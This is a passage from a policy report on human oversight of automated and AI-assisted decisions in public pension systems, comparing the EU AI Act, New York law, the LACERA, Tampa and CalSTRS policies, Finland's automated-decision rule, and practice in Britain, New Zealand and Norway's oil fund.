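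Sorting the mechanic's documents by type is a narrow procedural task. A summary of his medical file could well influence the outcome if it leaves out his surgeon's letter, even though summarising may look preparatory. A model that scores how disabled he is can't use the exemption, because under Article 6 a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their health or performance at work.

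Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

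Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of pension claims to be proportionate to the risk, but it doesn't require a person to approve every benefit decision. In some cases, oversight might mean monitoring the system instead of reviewing each output. The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two qualified people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 22 of the GDPR is therefore the firmer basis for a claimant who wants a person involved in her case. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms her.

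These high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Until then, any duty on a European pension office to involve a person when it uses AI on disability claims comes mainly from the GDPR and national law.

### New York's vanished review duty

New York came close to requiring a person for nearly every automated benefit decision. The New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act* (2023), known as the LOADinG Act, became law in December 2024. It barred state agencies from using automated systems in delivering public benefits without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify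 its decisions.

The Act would probably have covered the state pension system. Its definition of a state agency included any department or "officer of the state". The comptroller is the administrative head of the retirement system, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Retirement & Social Security Law Section 11*, and Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* places the system's rules under the Department of Audit and Control. The Act defined "public assistance benefit" to include any benefit the state had authority to grant, which would probably include an earned pension. The review duty also applied to systems affecting a constitutional right, and New York's constitution forbids the state to diminish or impair the pension benefits of retirement system members.

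The Act might even have covered the benefit calculator, because it named predefined rules as well as machine learning. It exempted calculators and spreadsheets, but seemingly only if they didn't materially affect someone's rights or benefits, and a program that sets a person's pension for life does affect them.

The review duty never took effect. It was due to start a year after the Act became law, but on 14 February 2025 the governor signed an amendment that removed it and the required impact assessments, as Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reports. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 822* (2025) replaced the review duty with a duty to publish lists of automated tools that agencies use in employment decisions. It also created a public inventory of state agencies' AI systems, including those that influence access to government benefits. The inventory can omit basic calculations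 and simple rule-based systems.

Legislators then tried again. Williams, in *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Government AI Safeguards*, reported on a broader law that the governor signed in December 2025, and noted that it wasn't clear whether lawmakers had agreed to revise it later. The New York State Senate text of that law brought back the definition of meaningful human review. But the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8831* (2026) repealed the new article on automated decisions by government agencies, and the governor signed the repeal on 13 February 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The surviving article is now the New York State Senate's *Automated Employment Decision-making In State Government* (2026), which deals with hiring and other employment decisions. (Readers who look up the law should know that Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 502*, an unofficial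 copy, still prints part of the repealed article.)

A surviving provision of the 2025 amendment may keep people in pension decisions by barring agencies from transferring state employees' current duties to an AI system. It appears to cover the retirement system's staff, so a machine-learning model probably couldn't take over a disability examiner's work before the provision expires in July 2028. A simple rule-based program might be allowed to, because the statute's definition of AI excludes such programs.

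This provision protects employees' jobs, and claimants benefit only indirectly. *New York’s LOADinG Act*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, notes that the original law combined accountability rules with extensive job protections. The legislature has since removed most of the accountability rules and kept the job protections. Under the current law, an examiner could keep her job and still approve every recommendation on her screen without reading it. The original Act at least required that she understand the system and have the power to change its decisions.

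### Why investment decisions come under different law

The financial entries in Annex III of the EU AI Act cover credit scores for individuals, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The annex doesn't list investment management, so an AI system that chooses bonds for a pension fund, or suggests how much to hold in property, isn't high-risk under that list. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't normally apply either, because selling a bond isn't a decision about an identifiable person.

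The omission makes some sense, because the high-risk list is mainly about threats to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and losing 1% of a fund on a bad trade doesn't in itself deny anyone a pension. But a bad investment strategy can do more financial damage than thousands of wrong benefit decisions. If 10,000 members each lost $2,700 a year to the misread factor, they would lose $27 million a year in total. A $500 billion fund loses that much when its value falls by about 0.005%.

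People must be involved in investment decisions mainly because trustees have a fiduciary duty. A board that adopted a model's proposed mix of assets without asking about the model's assumptions or the possible losses would have trouble showing that it had acted prudently, even if the fund did well.

In benefit decisions, the same duty gives an individual claimant less certainty than a rule such as Article 22 does. A board might prudently automate 50,000 routine calculations and spend the savings on disability examiners, but a member whose pension came out $2,700 short would still need someone with the authority to correct it.

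## The view that people decide and AI only prepares the work

The California statutes that name who must decide a benefit claim don't mention software, so the state's pension systems have had to write their own rules for it. LACERA, the Los Angeles County system, chose a strict one. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Public Summary* (2026) says that "People—not algorithms—make decisions". AI may help prepare a decision, but a person has to make it and answer for it.

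The fire and police pension fund in Tampa, Florida, takes the same view, and the CalSTRS board has been drafting similar principles. Agreeing that people should decide is easier than saying what a person must do before a decision counts as theirs.

### The rules at LACERA and Tampa

LACERA's policy took effect on 4 March 2026 and needed the chief executive's approval. Staff may use AI for research, summaries, first drafts and ideas, but not to produce final decisions, final communications or official records. Staff must check the figures and citations in an AI-assisted draft against trusted sources and approve the draft before anyone uses or shares it.

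LACERA also treats finished work as the staff's own, even if AI wrote the first version. If an AI summary of the county mechanic's medical file leaves out his surgeon's letter and the investigator passes the summary on, she is responsible for the omission. This rule gives her a good reason to open the original file.

The board of the City of Tampa Fire and Police Pension Fund has its own AI policy, dated August 2025. The policy allows AI forecasts that supplement investment decisions, software that sorts documents, and models that check for irregular benefit payments. It doesn't allow AI to "render decisions or create final correspondence". It also prohibits "black-box decision-making" in fiduciary matters, so trustees, staff and auditors must be able to get an explanation of any model the fund uses in a decision. Vendors must disclose how their algorithms work and submit to any audits their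 contracts provide for.

Both policies are less clear about what the person does. LACERA promises that people make decisions, then explains that trained professionals "review and approve" them. Tampa's policy prohibits automated final decisions on eligibility, benefit adjustments and rejected claims "without human review". This seems to allow them with review, although the same policy bars AI from making decisions at all. An examiner who reads and approves a finished refusal has reviewed a decision but may not have made it.

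These rules are harder to apply to chatbots because their replies go to members without a staff member approving them. Tampa lets chatbots answer common questions if they give no binding advice on benefits or money. LACERA's summary contains no such exception, and a chatbot that composes its own answers would seem to break the rule on final communications, though one that only picks from answers staff have written might comply. In one scenario that Singh put to the CalSTRS trustees, a chatbot also answers questions about members' accounts, which goes further than Tampa's policy.

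### How CalSTRS arrived at its draft principles

CalSTRS started with a policy for staff, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024), and its chief executive approved a revised version in September 2025. The policy lets employees use approved tools to inform their decisions, but the tools "must not replace critical human judgment" where a decision is ethical, legal or complex. This reserves less for people than LACERA's rule does, because a routine pension calculation may be none of these. A lawyer could argue, however, that every pension decision is a legal one.

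In October 2025 CalSTRS set up a working group of two trustees and five executives to define the board's role in overseeing technology. Over the next six months the group consulted two other public pension organisations, two academics and two outside advisers. One of the academics, Param Vir Singh of Carnegie Mellon University, also briefed the full board in March and told trustees that AI can inform decisions but humans still make them, according to CalSTRS's *Governing in the age of AI*.

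The working group's report, presented to the CalSTRS board on 28 May (CalSTRS, 2026), advised against a separate AI committee. The board already oversaw strategy, investments, risk and members' trust, and the group wanted trustees to consider AI as part of that work. One of the pension funds the group consulted had set up a technology subcommittee, then disbanded it as the organisation matured.

The group recommended that oversight depend on risk. Trustees would approve the approach to the highest-risk uses of AI, oversee other uses with material effects, and leave low-risk ones to staff. This is a sensible use of trustees' time, but it depends on someone sorting the uses correctly. The group asked staff for a periodic overview by category. It thought a detailed inventory was unlikely to help and might cause confusion or harm CalSTRS's reputation. But if the overview used a category such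 as "document summaries", trustees might not learn that one tool summarises meeting minutes and another summarises the medical evidence in disability claims.

Staff asked trustees for "consensus direction" on the report instead of a formal vote, according to CalSTRS's *Board/Staff AI* (2026). CalSTRS had already retained Singh to help write the principles with Mosaic, the board's governance consultant.

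The July draft has seven beliefs and five principles. One belief is that human judgement "should remain primary" in decisions that affect members or have material investment implications. Under the principle on human accountability, CalSTRS's people are fully responsible for decisions that AI has influenced and are expected to explain and stand behind them. The principle on human judgement is that AI should strengthen staff's judgement and discretion and help the team develop. CalSTRS would adopt AI only where it helps meet its fiduciary obligations, and would use it in ways that preserve public trust and avoid unfair outcomes.

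Singh and Mosaic warned trustees that principles "can be easy to agree with in isolation", so they divided trustees and executives into small groups and gave each group 30 minutes to test one principle on a scenario. The agenda in CalSTRS's *Board meeting* (2026) lists the session as information, not action, so the draft did not become board policy in July. The plan was to bring refined versions to the September meeting, and the wording the board approves may differ.

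### Reasons for leaving the decision to a person

If the mechanic loses his claim, someone has to tell him why and defend the answer if he appeals. This is the main reason CalSTRS's documents give for leaving decisions to people. Singh told the working group that the board sets the boundaries for AI and is therefore accountable for every decision AI supports. Britain's regulator of workplace pensions has described what such accountability might involve. According to Mayer Brown's *The Pensions Regulator Sets Out Seven Principles For Trustees' Use Of AI* (2026), when AI significantly influences a decision, trustees should be able to say what the tool relied on, what checks people made, why they accepted or rejected its output, and who decided.

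An examiner who had read the mechanic's file could answer all of that. If the refusal had come from a machine-learning model, staff could describe the model and its test results but might not know why it gave more weight to one doctor than to the other. A regulatory expert told the working group that AI often works in ways its creators can't fully explain.

This argument is strongest for disability claims and much weaker for an ordinary calculation, because a rules-based program can print every step it took. People can't always explain their decisions either. In the Bolke appeal, CalSTRS couldn't satisfy the judge about how it had reached its own decision. Accountability alone doesn't require a person to decide each case. In *TPR clarifies expectations for responsible use of AI in workplace pensions*, The Pensions Regulator holds trustees and scheme managers accountable for outcomes whether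 or not AI supports the decision. Beyond accountability, a person who decides a case brings knowledge of that case and the ability to discuss it.

Another reason to leave decisions to people is to keep members' trust. Pensions Expert reported that Nausicaa Delfas, chief executive of Britain's pensions regulator, called trust "the most valuable asset in our system". Trust matters especially in a public system because a teacher who loses confidence in her pension system can't simply move her pension to a competitor, as she could a savings account. LACERA therefore promises members that "knowledgeable professionals" will make and communicate the decisions that affect their benefits.

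LACERA cites no survey of what its members want, and they may not all want the same thing. A widow waiting for her first payment might prefer a correct automatic answer today to a person's answer in six weeks, while a man whose disability claim was denied will probably want to talk to someone. The promise is also risky, because if members learned that examiners were approving AI drafts after ten seconds each, LACERA could lose more trust than a system that had openly automated the same decisions.

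All three systems also want to protect confidential records. LACERA doesn't allow any health information into outside AI systems. CalSTRS bans the use of members' personally identifiable information in generative AI, and defines such information as any combination of details that can distinguish one person from another. Read literally, the ban would rule out Singh's own example, a letter explaining how a new law affects one teacher's estimate. Staff could remove her name, but her salary, birth date and school might still identify her.

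Confidentiality is a good reason for restricting which tools staff use, but not for requiring a person to make the decision. A program that ran entirely on LACERA's own secure computers could refuse a claim without disclosing anything, while a human examiner could breach confidentiality by pasting the file into a public chatbot.

Singh also warned that a local error can "instantly scale" into a liability for the whole system. Suppose 50 examiners each decide 200 disability claims a year, and one of them misunderstands a rule that matters in a tenth of the claims, so she gets up to 20 wrong. If a model that decides all 10,000 claims has learned the same mistake, up to 1,000 people get the wrong answer. Colleagues might also notice that the examiner decides such cases differently, but the model would decide them all the same way, leaving no such difference to notice.

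One examiner's 20 errors could be harder to find than a model's, because the model's mistake follows a pattern. Once staff discover it, they can search for everyone it affected and correct the cases together, whereas an examiner's misunderstanding may stay hidden in her files for years. The risk of errors at scale is therefore a strong reason to test a system before it goes live and to check samples afterwards. It justifies having a person review every case only if that person would notice the error, and 50 reviewers who rely on the same faulty output might all miss it.

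### AI that flags benefit calculations

In one of CalSTRS's five scenarios, an AI tool reviews members' benefit calculations and flags possible inconsistencies, which staff check before making final decisions. The view that people decide and AI only prepares the work seems easy to defend here, because staff can recalculate a flagged number without trusting the tool or understanding how it works.

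It is less easy once one asks about the calculations that the tool doesn't flag. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 calculations contain an error. Staff who check all 10,000 find 90% of the errors and miss 20. The tool flags 500 calculations, including 80% of those with errors, and staff correct every real error among them. CalSTRS could use such a tool in two ways:

| How staff use the tool | Calculations staff check | Errors left |
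|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10,000 | 20 |
| Staff check everything, then look again at what the tool flags | 10,000, plus a second look at 500 | 4 |
| Staff check only what the tool flags | 500 | 40 |

(The figure of 4 assumes that the tool is as good at catching the errors staff miss as it is at catching the others. If both find the same errors difficult, more will remain.)

If staff check everything and use the flags as a second opinion, people still decide and members get more accurate pensions. According to CalSTRS, Stanford researcher Ashby Monk similarly suggested to the working group that early pilots use AI alongside existing processes, to check work and analyse past decisions, before it replaces any of them.

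If staff check only the flagged calculations, they do a twentieth of the work and leave twice as many errors as they would without the tool. A board might reasonably accept that and use the time saved for disability claims. But it could no longer tell members that a person had approved every pension, because the tool would have settled 9,500 of them by not flagging them. Singh's scenario, as written, fits either arrangement, as would a policy that required human review of "AI output" without specifying whether the absence of a flag counts as output.

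### AI that makes the first investment recommendation

In the scenario on human judgement, staff use an AI tool to research an investment, summarise the findings and highlight the main risks. The tool also gives an initial recommendation before staff discuss the decision. The group that Singh and Mosaic assigned to this scenario included Scott Chan, the chief investment officer, and Harry Keiley, who chairs the board's Investment Committee.

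People keep the final decision in this scenario. Whether their judgement is still "primary" depends on what the word means, and the draft doesn't define it. If it means only that a person decides last, their judgement is primary. If it means that people form their own view before they see the tool's, it isn't, because the scenario's design prevents that. If it means that people's reasons determine the result, we can't tell from the order of events alone.

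The order matters because staff can't check a recommendation the way they can check a sum. Suppose the tool reads the documents of 40 private equity funds and recommends committing $300 million to one of them. Staff might spend two hours on that fund's fees, managers and past returns, and turn it down if they find a problem. But the recommendation would still have determined which fund they studied. The other 39 might get ten minutes in total, even if an experienced analyst starting from the documents would have picked one of those.

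The difficulty is worse in another of CalSTRS's scenarios, where trustees use an AI tool to summarise board papers and suggest questions. If CalSTRS adopted both tools, the first could recommend an investment strategy, and the second could summarise the staff paper about it and suggest what trustees should ask. People would take part at every stage and cast every vote, but they might never discuss an assumption that the first tool got wrong and the second left out of its summary.

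Supporters of this view can reasonably reply that chief investment officers have always relied on recommendations written by others, usually junior analysts, and no one concludes that the analysts run the fund. LACERA tells staff to treat AI output as a starting point that needs critical review. Under the British regulator's test, trustees should be able to explain why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. On this account, if staff can give their own reasons and sometimes reject what the tool proposes, their judgement is primary even though the tool's recommendation came first.

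An AI tool is only partly comparable to an analyst. A chief investment officer can ask an analyst what she left out, and learns over several years where she tends to be too optimistic. Analysts also disagree with one another, and that disagreement may be lost when a whole department uses the same tool. Junior analysts learn to judge investments partly by writing first recommendations and hearing why they were wrong. Under CalSTRS's draft principle, AI should help staff "grow and develop", which is hard to reconcile with having software write those recommendations instead.

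As written, the scenario fits the accountability principle more clearly than it fits the belief that human judgement comes first. CalSTRS could fix this by applying Monk's advice to investments too. Analysts would write down their own recommendation before opening the tool's, and the discussion would start from the differences. That would use up most of the time the tool was supposed to save. A compromise, following the working group's rule of matching oversight to risk, would be for analysts to write their recommendation first on the largest commitments and read the tool's first on small ones.

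## The view that only decisions needing judgement require a person

LACERA's promise that people make the decisions applies to a disputed disability claim and also to a $54,000 pension that can be checked with a calculator. Finland's parliament set a narrower requirement in 2023. A Finnish authority can issue a decision that no person has reviewed if the case requires no judgement, or if a person has already made the necessary judgements.

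Finnish institutions began automating decisions before there was a specific law to govern the practice. Varma, a pension insurer, was automating old-age pension decisions in 2017. In 2018 and 2019 parliament's Constitutional Law Committee found four bills too vague about which decisions software could make. In November 2019 a deputy parliamentary ombudsman, who checks that authorities obey the law, found the Tax Administration's automated procedure unlawful because no precise statute supported it. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), the bill behind the present rule, recounts this history. Pension and insurance companies objected to some of the bill's requirements and asked for an exemption. The Government refused because general administrative law also covers private companies when they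 carry out public tasks.

### The Finnish rule step by step

The rule is a new chapter of the Administrative Procedure Act, added by *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), which took effect on 1 May 2023. It covers any decision that closes a case without a person reviewing and approving it. According to the Finnish Government, the person has to go through the content of the decision and check that it is correct. An examiner who approved 300 finished letters in an afternoon without reading them would have issued 300 automated decisions, and each would have to satisfy the rule.

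A case can qualify for an automated decision if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has assessed the parts that do. To find cases of the first kind, an authority looks for what the Government calls type cases. These recur with the same essential features, and the authority believes it should always decide them by the same rule. Sometimes the statute is clear enough to provide that rule. Otherwise the authority has to commit itself to an interpretation beforehand, for example that income above a certain figure always meets a condition.

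The Government gives a tax deduction as an example of a case that is only partly routine. An official reads the taxpayer's reasons for claiming the deduction, decides whether they are good enough and enters the answer. The system then completes the decision from that answer and the other data. If the official works out the whole legal result herself, a person has decided the case and the rule doesn't apply.

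The system must follow processing rules that people have written in advance, based on the law. The Government takes this to exclude systems that learn from data, because they work with probabilities instead of rules. The authority must be able to give a legal basis for every processing rule. It can still use other software to collect documents or draft a decision, as long as an official properly reviews the draft.

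Before a new system goes live, the authority must make a formal adoption decision confirming that it has met the legal conditions. Veritas, another Finnish pension insurer, says that it must first document the processing rules and who is responsible for each task, and that it publishes each adoption decision on its website.

In Finland, the claimant can ask the institution to correct any part of an automated decision, free of charge, and a person must decide that request. A right to go to court isn't enough, because a court is not the body that made the decision. The Government cites EU guidance that the person handling the request needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information, including anything new from the claimant. Finland had to provide such safeguards to use the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act doesn't require a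 right to request correction if the institution grants the claim and no other party is involved, but any right of appeal in other laws remains.

Parliament also changed the test. Under the bill, an authority could automate a case if it had concluded beforehand that the case needed no individual judgement. The enacted test depends on whether the case needs such judgement, so the authority's opinion presumably doesn't settle the question. Varma's *Adoption Decision* of August 2024 still uses the bill's wording.

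### What Varma and Keva automate

Varma has automated old-age pension decisions since 2 June 2017 and partial old-age pension decisions since 11 November 2021. For an employee's old-age pension, its system checks whether the applicant has reached the earliest retirement age for her year of birth and has left the job she is retiring from. Varma identifies the situations in which a person has to consider the case, sends those cases to a person, and decides the rest automatically. It calls this an exclusion technique.

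The weakness of this technique is that the system also decides unusual cases that nobody thought to exclude. The Finnish Government says that systems typically work the other way, deciding only cases that meet set conditions and passing all others to staff. The two designs may differ little in practice, since Varma's system also has to confirm the applicant's age and the end of her job. For partial pensions, Varma also lets staff stop the automated procedure if they find a reason to.

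Keva, which provides pensions for Finland's public sector, explains its reasoning in more detail in *Beslut om införande av automatiserat beslutsförfarande* (2024). The decision concerns partial early old-age pensions, which let people draw part of their pension early. Keva treats entitlement and amount as separate questions. An applicant is entitled if she has reached the required age and isn't receiving certain other benefits, such as another pension based on her own work. Keva can establish both facts without exercising judgement.

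The amount is harder to work out but needs no more judgement. Keva's system applies the calculation rules that were in force when the applicant earned each part of her income, so one pension can involve several sets of rules. A clerk doing this by hand could easily make a mistake but would have no discretion.

If an applicant's data are too incomplete for an automated decision, or the applicant makes a claim about the data, Keva investigates before returning the case to the automated process. A person decides requests that need individual judgement, such as a request to backdate a pension by more than three months. Before adopting the procedure, Keva tested whether it followed the processing rules and whether its letters used clear and proper language. Applicants can't appeal against Keva's decision to adopt the procedure, but they can challenge the lawfulness of the automated procedure when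 they appeal against their own pension decisions.

Adoption decisions are a limited check because Varma, Keva and Ilmarinen were each judging a system they already relied on. They were using these systems when the law took effect and had 18 months to make them comply. All three made their adoption decisions for old-age or partial pensions between August and October 2024, shortly before that period ended, and each concluded that its own system complied.

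### An old-age claim and a disability claim

Suppose a warehouse worker whose pension is with Ilmarinen reaches retirement age in August, leaves her job and applies for a pension from 1 September. Her date of birth determines whether she is old enough. Her employer reports her pay and the end of her job to a national incomes register, normally within five days of each payday. According to Ilmarinen, its system first issues a provisional decision, which she can't appeal, based on earnings up to the month the pension starts. Once the last pay and the end date are in the register, the system issues the final decision with instructions for appealing. If she appeals, a person examines the case.

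Her claim requires no judgement, so on this view it doesn't need a person. But suppose she applied late and wants eight months of back payments at €1,800 a month. The law allows three months, or €5,400, without any explanation. The other €9,000 depends on whether she had a valid reason for the delay, such as spending the winter in intensive care, or simply forgot about the form. Ilmarinen sends that claim to a person.

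The claim from the county mechanic with the failed back operation would fail the test under a rule like Finland's, because someone has to assess the conflicting evidence about what he can lift and what his job requires. An examiner could assess it and enter her conclusion, and the system could then check his service, calculate the pension and issue the letter. Since her conclusion would largely settle the claim, the decision might not count as automated under the Finnish definition.

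The examiner would still have to assess every part of the decision that needs judgement. Suppose the screen asked her only how much the claimant can lift. She enters 50 pounds, and the system refuses the claim because it assumes colleagues will share the heavier lifts in his job description. The refusal would break the rule even though her name is on the file, because she never considered whether colleagues do share those lifts. Scoring his disability with a machine-learning model would break it more plainly, because no one would have written the processing rules.

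The Finnish Government also rules out automation where one official must present a case to another for decision, because that procedure requires two people, each responsible for their part. At LACERA, staff similarly make recommendations on disability claims and the board decides, so adopting the Finnish rule there would probably change little for the mechanic.

### Turning judgement into a rule

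An institution can make a decision routine by settling in advance how it will use its judgement. Ilmarinen does this with the insured income of self-employed people, on which their contributions and future pensions depend. The law defines this income roughly as what it would reasonably cost to hire someone equally skilled to do the work, and requires an overall assessment. The Finnish Centre for Pensions, a central body for the sector, recommends a range for each applicant. Ilmarinen approves requests within the range automatically and sends the others to a person.

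Suppose the range for a hairdresser is €28,000 to €36,000. If she asks for €30,000, the system confirms it, even if someone who looked closely at her business would have said €35,000. A request for €27,000 goes to a person. The system is easy to defend as a way to treat similar businesses alike, but it fits poorly with the Government's own example of a routine case, an application with clear conditions and no overall assessment. The Government does allow thresholds, however, and Ilmarinen's range works like a pair of thresholds.

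The recommended range comes from a model based on statistics and past practice. Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, would probably not allow that, because it doesn't use rules based on machine learning, or on statistical or scientific modelling, to make automated decisions. It also automates a decision only if the issues are "completely indisputable". The decisions it lists include raising benefit rates when the law requires it, cancelling a benefit after the recipient's death and awarding student aid as requested, but no pension awards.

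Even that standard leaves some room for argument. Kela automatically cancels certain benefits when the recipient doesn't answer a request for information during a review. The missing reply may be indisputable, but it doesn't show whether the recipient ignored the request or was in hospital.

### Broader rules in Britain and New Zealand

Britain's main provision on computer decisions makes no exception for decisions that need judgement. *Use of computers*, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, lets a computer make any decision that the responsible minister could make under a long list of benefit laws, provided that an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. The list includes the law on the state pension and several laws on disability benefits. On its own terms, the section would therefore let a computer refuse the mechanic's claim.

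The officer is responsible for running the computer and doesn't have to know anything about the mechanic's back. Where a contractor can make the decision, the responsible person can even be the contractor. Other laws may give the claimant more protection. In 2022 the Finnish Government noted that British data protection law gave people one month to ask for a fully automated decision to be reconsidered, or for a new decision involving a person.

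New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development also allows software to decide more than Finland does, but attaches more conditions. *About MSD's Automated Decision-Making Standard*, last reviewed in 2026, allows automated processes to use machine learning and make discretionary decisions. A named "Business Owner" is accountable for each process. Before launch, the ministry has to assess whether the process is accurate and reliable, and whether it could wrongly deny people support. If staff can't remove or sufficiently reduce bias, they must bring a person back into the decision.

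Before automating a discretionary decision, staff must identify any legal risk, and the Business Owner can have it removed, have it reduced, or accept it. That last option is the weakest part of the standard, because the Business Owner is not the person who would lose a benefit. The standard is better on appeals, because a person must review any challenged decision and can correct it and look beyond the part that software handled. If a claimant lost support because of a wrong date in her file, the reviewer could correct the date instead of just confirming that the software had applied it properly.

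The ministry's published examples are modest: renewing jobseekers' support when all the criteria are met, checking whether student applicants already receive a benefit, and inviting young people to join a service. They show how the ministry might handle a routine pension renewal, but are little evidence of whether its safeguards would be enough for a disability claim.

### The case for automating the routine decisions

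Speed is the most obvious benefit. When the Finnish Government wrote its bill, the Tax Administration was issuing at least 14.5 million automated decisions a year. If officials spent five minutes on each, they would need 1.2 million hours, the working year of about 750 people. Pension systems decide far fewer cases, but a retiree who has stopped earning will notice a month's delay.

Staff could spend the time saved on claims that need it. Suppose a pension system receives 20,000 old-age claims and 4,000 disability claims a year, and staff spend half an hour on each old-age claim. Automating 80% of the old-age claims would free 8,000 hours, enough for two more hours on every disability claim. Kela says it can use the capacity it saves for advice and support. The Finnish test does not require this, so a legislature could instead cut the budget by the amount saved and leave disability examiners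 as busy as before.

Equal treatment is a better argument for the Finnish line, because that line depends on written rules. Two applicants with the same birth date, end date and earnings get the same pension, regardless of who would have handled their files. A lawyer can also read the processing rules and argue that one misstates the law, whereas with a machine-learning model she might have no written rule to challenge.

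The LACERA view is hard to justify for these cases. An official who approves the $54,000 pension adds at most a second check, which separate software could also provide, and the mechanic would benefit more from her time.

### When the record is wrong

A claim can look routine only because the record is wrong. Suppose an employer reported a worker's monthly pay as €2,400 instead of €4,200 for a whole year. If her pension accrues at 1.5% of each year's pay, she loses 1.5% of the missing €21,600, or €324 from her pension every year for life. Her age, end date and pay are all on file, so nothing would prompt the system to send her claim to a person. A missing job can be just as hard to detect, because an empty year looks the same whether she was abroad or her employer never reported her.

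Supporters can reply that a clerk would see the same register and probably approve the same wrong pension. They can also propose rules, such as sending a claim to a person whenever someone's pay fell by more than 40% for one year and then recovered, which would catch this worker's case. But someone has to think of each rule beforehand, whereas a clerk who telephoned her about something else might learn of the mistake by chance. If clerks rarely call applicants, requiring one to approve every claim would gain little.

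Finland's approach relies heavily on claimants to notice mistakes in the data. The Finnish Government acknowledges that people may be unable to tell whether an automated decision used the right data, so an authority that issues no written decision has to give the person the data it used. Riikka Koulu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, and her colleague Terhi Esko studied the comments submitted while officials drafted the legislation. They concluded that digital administration turns individuals into quality controllers, according to India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*.

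Claimants are often well placed to do this, since a worker usually knows where she worked better than a clerk does. But a widow may have no idea what her husband earned in 1987. Ilmarinen also relies on a provision that lets it grant a claim without giving reasons. The worker above has been granted a pension, so she could receive €27 a month too little without the explanation that might have made her question the amount.

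Institutions could do more of the checking themselves by sending each applicant her earnings history before the decision and asking about unexplained gaps. The Ministry of Social Development forbids automation that adds to the burden on the people affected, and requires clear guidance for anyone who enters data that an automated decision will use. Employers' payroll clerks need this guidance as much as applicants do.

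They could also audit samples of finished decisions. The Finnish Government notes that Sweden's national audit office studied three agencies in 2020, including the one that runs social insurance, and recommended closer monitoring of whether automated decisions were correct and lawful. The audit has to check the data as well as the software. Keva tested whether its procedure followed the processing rules, but a procedure can follow them and still use the wrong salary. To find that error, someone would have to compare the register with payslips or ask the worker. If an auditor did this for 400 of 20,000 automated pensions and found six errors, the estimate for all 20,000 would be about 300. The adoption decisions of Varma, Keva and Ilmarinen contain no error rates of this kind, although Brazil has some for its automated decisions.

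## The view that AI should be given more authority as it proves reliable

Some large investors think an AI system's record should count, and they expect to let AI make certain decisions once it has done well enough at them, within limits that people set. Under LACERA's rule and Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, the record makes no difference. LACERA's rule depends on whether a person made the decision, and the Finnish rule on whether the case needs judgement. Neither would allow a machine-learning model to decide a disability claim, even if it had already got 10,000 of them right.

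Pension funds already give more authority to staff who prove reliable. CalPERS sets higher dollar limits for its more senior investment staff, and people generally reach senior posts by doing well in junior ones. An AI system could earn authority in similar steps. Staff would first check all its work, then only the doubtful cases, and finally monitor it while it acted. If they kept checking everything after they had stopped finding errors, the fund would lose most of the time the system was supposed to save.

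### Norway's fund

In March 2026, officials at Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund under a mandate from the finance ministry, told a seminar that AI would eventually make some investment decisions under human supervision. They weren't allowing this yet because the tools still made errors, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions*. Around half of the fund's 700 employees were writing their own AI tools with Claude, a language model from Anthropic, mainly to gather information, for instance when monitoring the 7,000 companies the fund invests in or preparing for meetings.

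Stian Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning and AI, said that agents would in time make limited decisions while "we just monitor what it does". That would be a large change. The fund's tools now flag companies for possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud, and staff always check the information before making an investment or risk decision, according to cash.ch's *Norwegens Staatsfonds setzt auf KI zur Früherkennung von Investmentrisiken*. If staff only monitored, an agent could sell the shares without that check unless an analyst noticed in time to stop it.

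The fund says this screening has let it sell several holdings before the wider market reacted. Judging whether the tools deserve more authority would also require knowing how many of their warnings were wrong and how many bad companies they missed.

The fund is less cautious in trading, where it uses AI to analyse when to trade, which reduces its transaction costs. Chief executive Nicolai Tangen told Reuters that the fund doesn't automate investment decisions as some firms do, because it is a long-term investor rather than a high-frequency trader, which may hold a share for less than a second. An investor who plans to keep a share for ten years loses little by thinking about it for another week, so the fund can wait for better evidence about its agents.

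The fund has automated much of its other work. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's review of 2023–2025, the fund has fully automated parts of its bond trading so that staff can concentrate on high-value trades. Norges Bank Investment Management also handles 98% of its 49 million transactions a year automatically, but this is poor evidence of how far the fund has automated its investment decisions. According to the review, it settled only about 1.4 million trades in those three years, or some 470,000 a year. Settled trades would then make up only about 1% of the transactions, and the rest is presumably other processing.

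It is hard to tell how much AI has saved, because neither Tangen nor the fund's review separates its contribution from that of other factors. Tangen told a parliamentary committee in May that trading costs had fallen by 30%, or NOK 4.8 billion, between 2023 and 2025, and called AI a significant part of the measures behind the reduction (*Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, 2026). The fund's review also gives a reduction of about 30%, but puts it at NOK 5.8 billion and credits reorganised teams, more trading in large blocks and better market conditions as well as AI.

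Trading is a sensible place to start because an AI system can build up a record there quickly. An algorithm might save an average of one basis point (0.01%) per trade, with a standard deviation of 50 basis points between trades. If the trades are independent, the standard error of the average falls to half a basis point after 10,000 trades, so the average saving is two standard errors above zero. At 470,000 trades a year, that takes about eight days. By the same test, CalPERS would need about a century to show that its staff are skilled at choosing investments.

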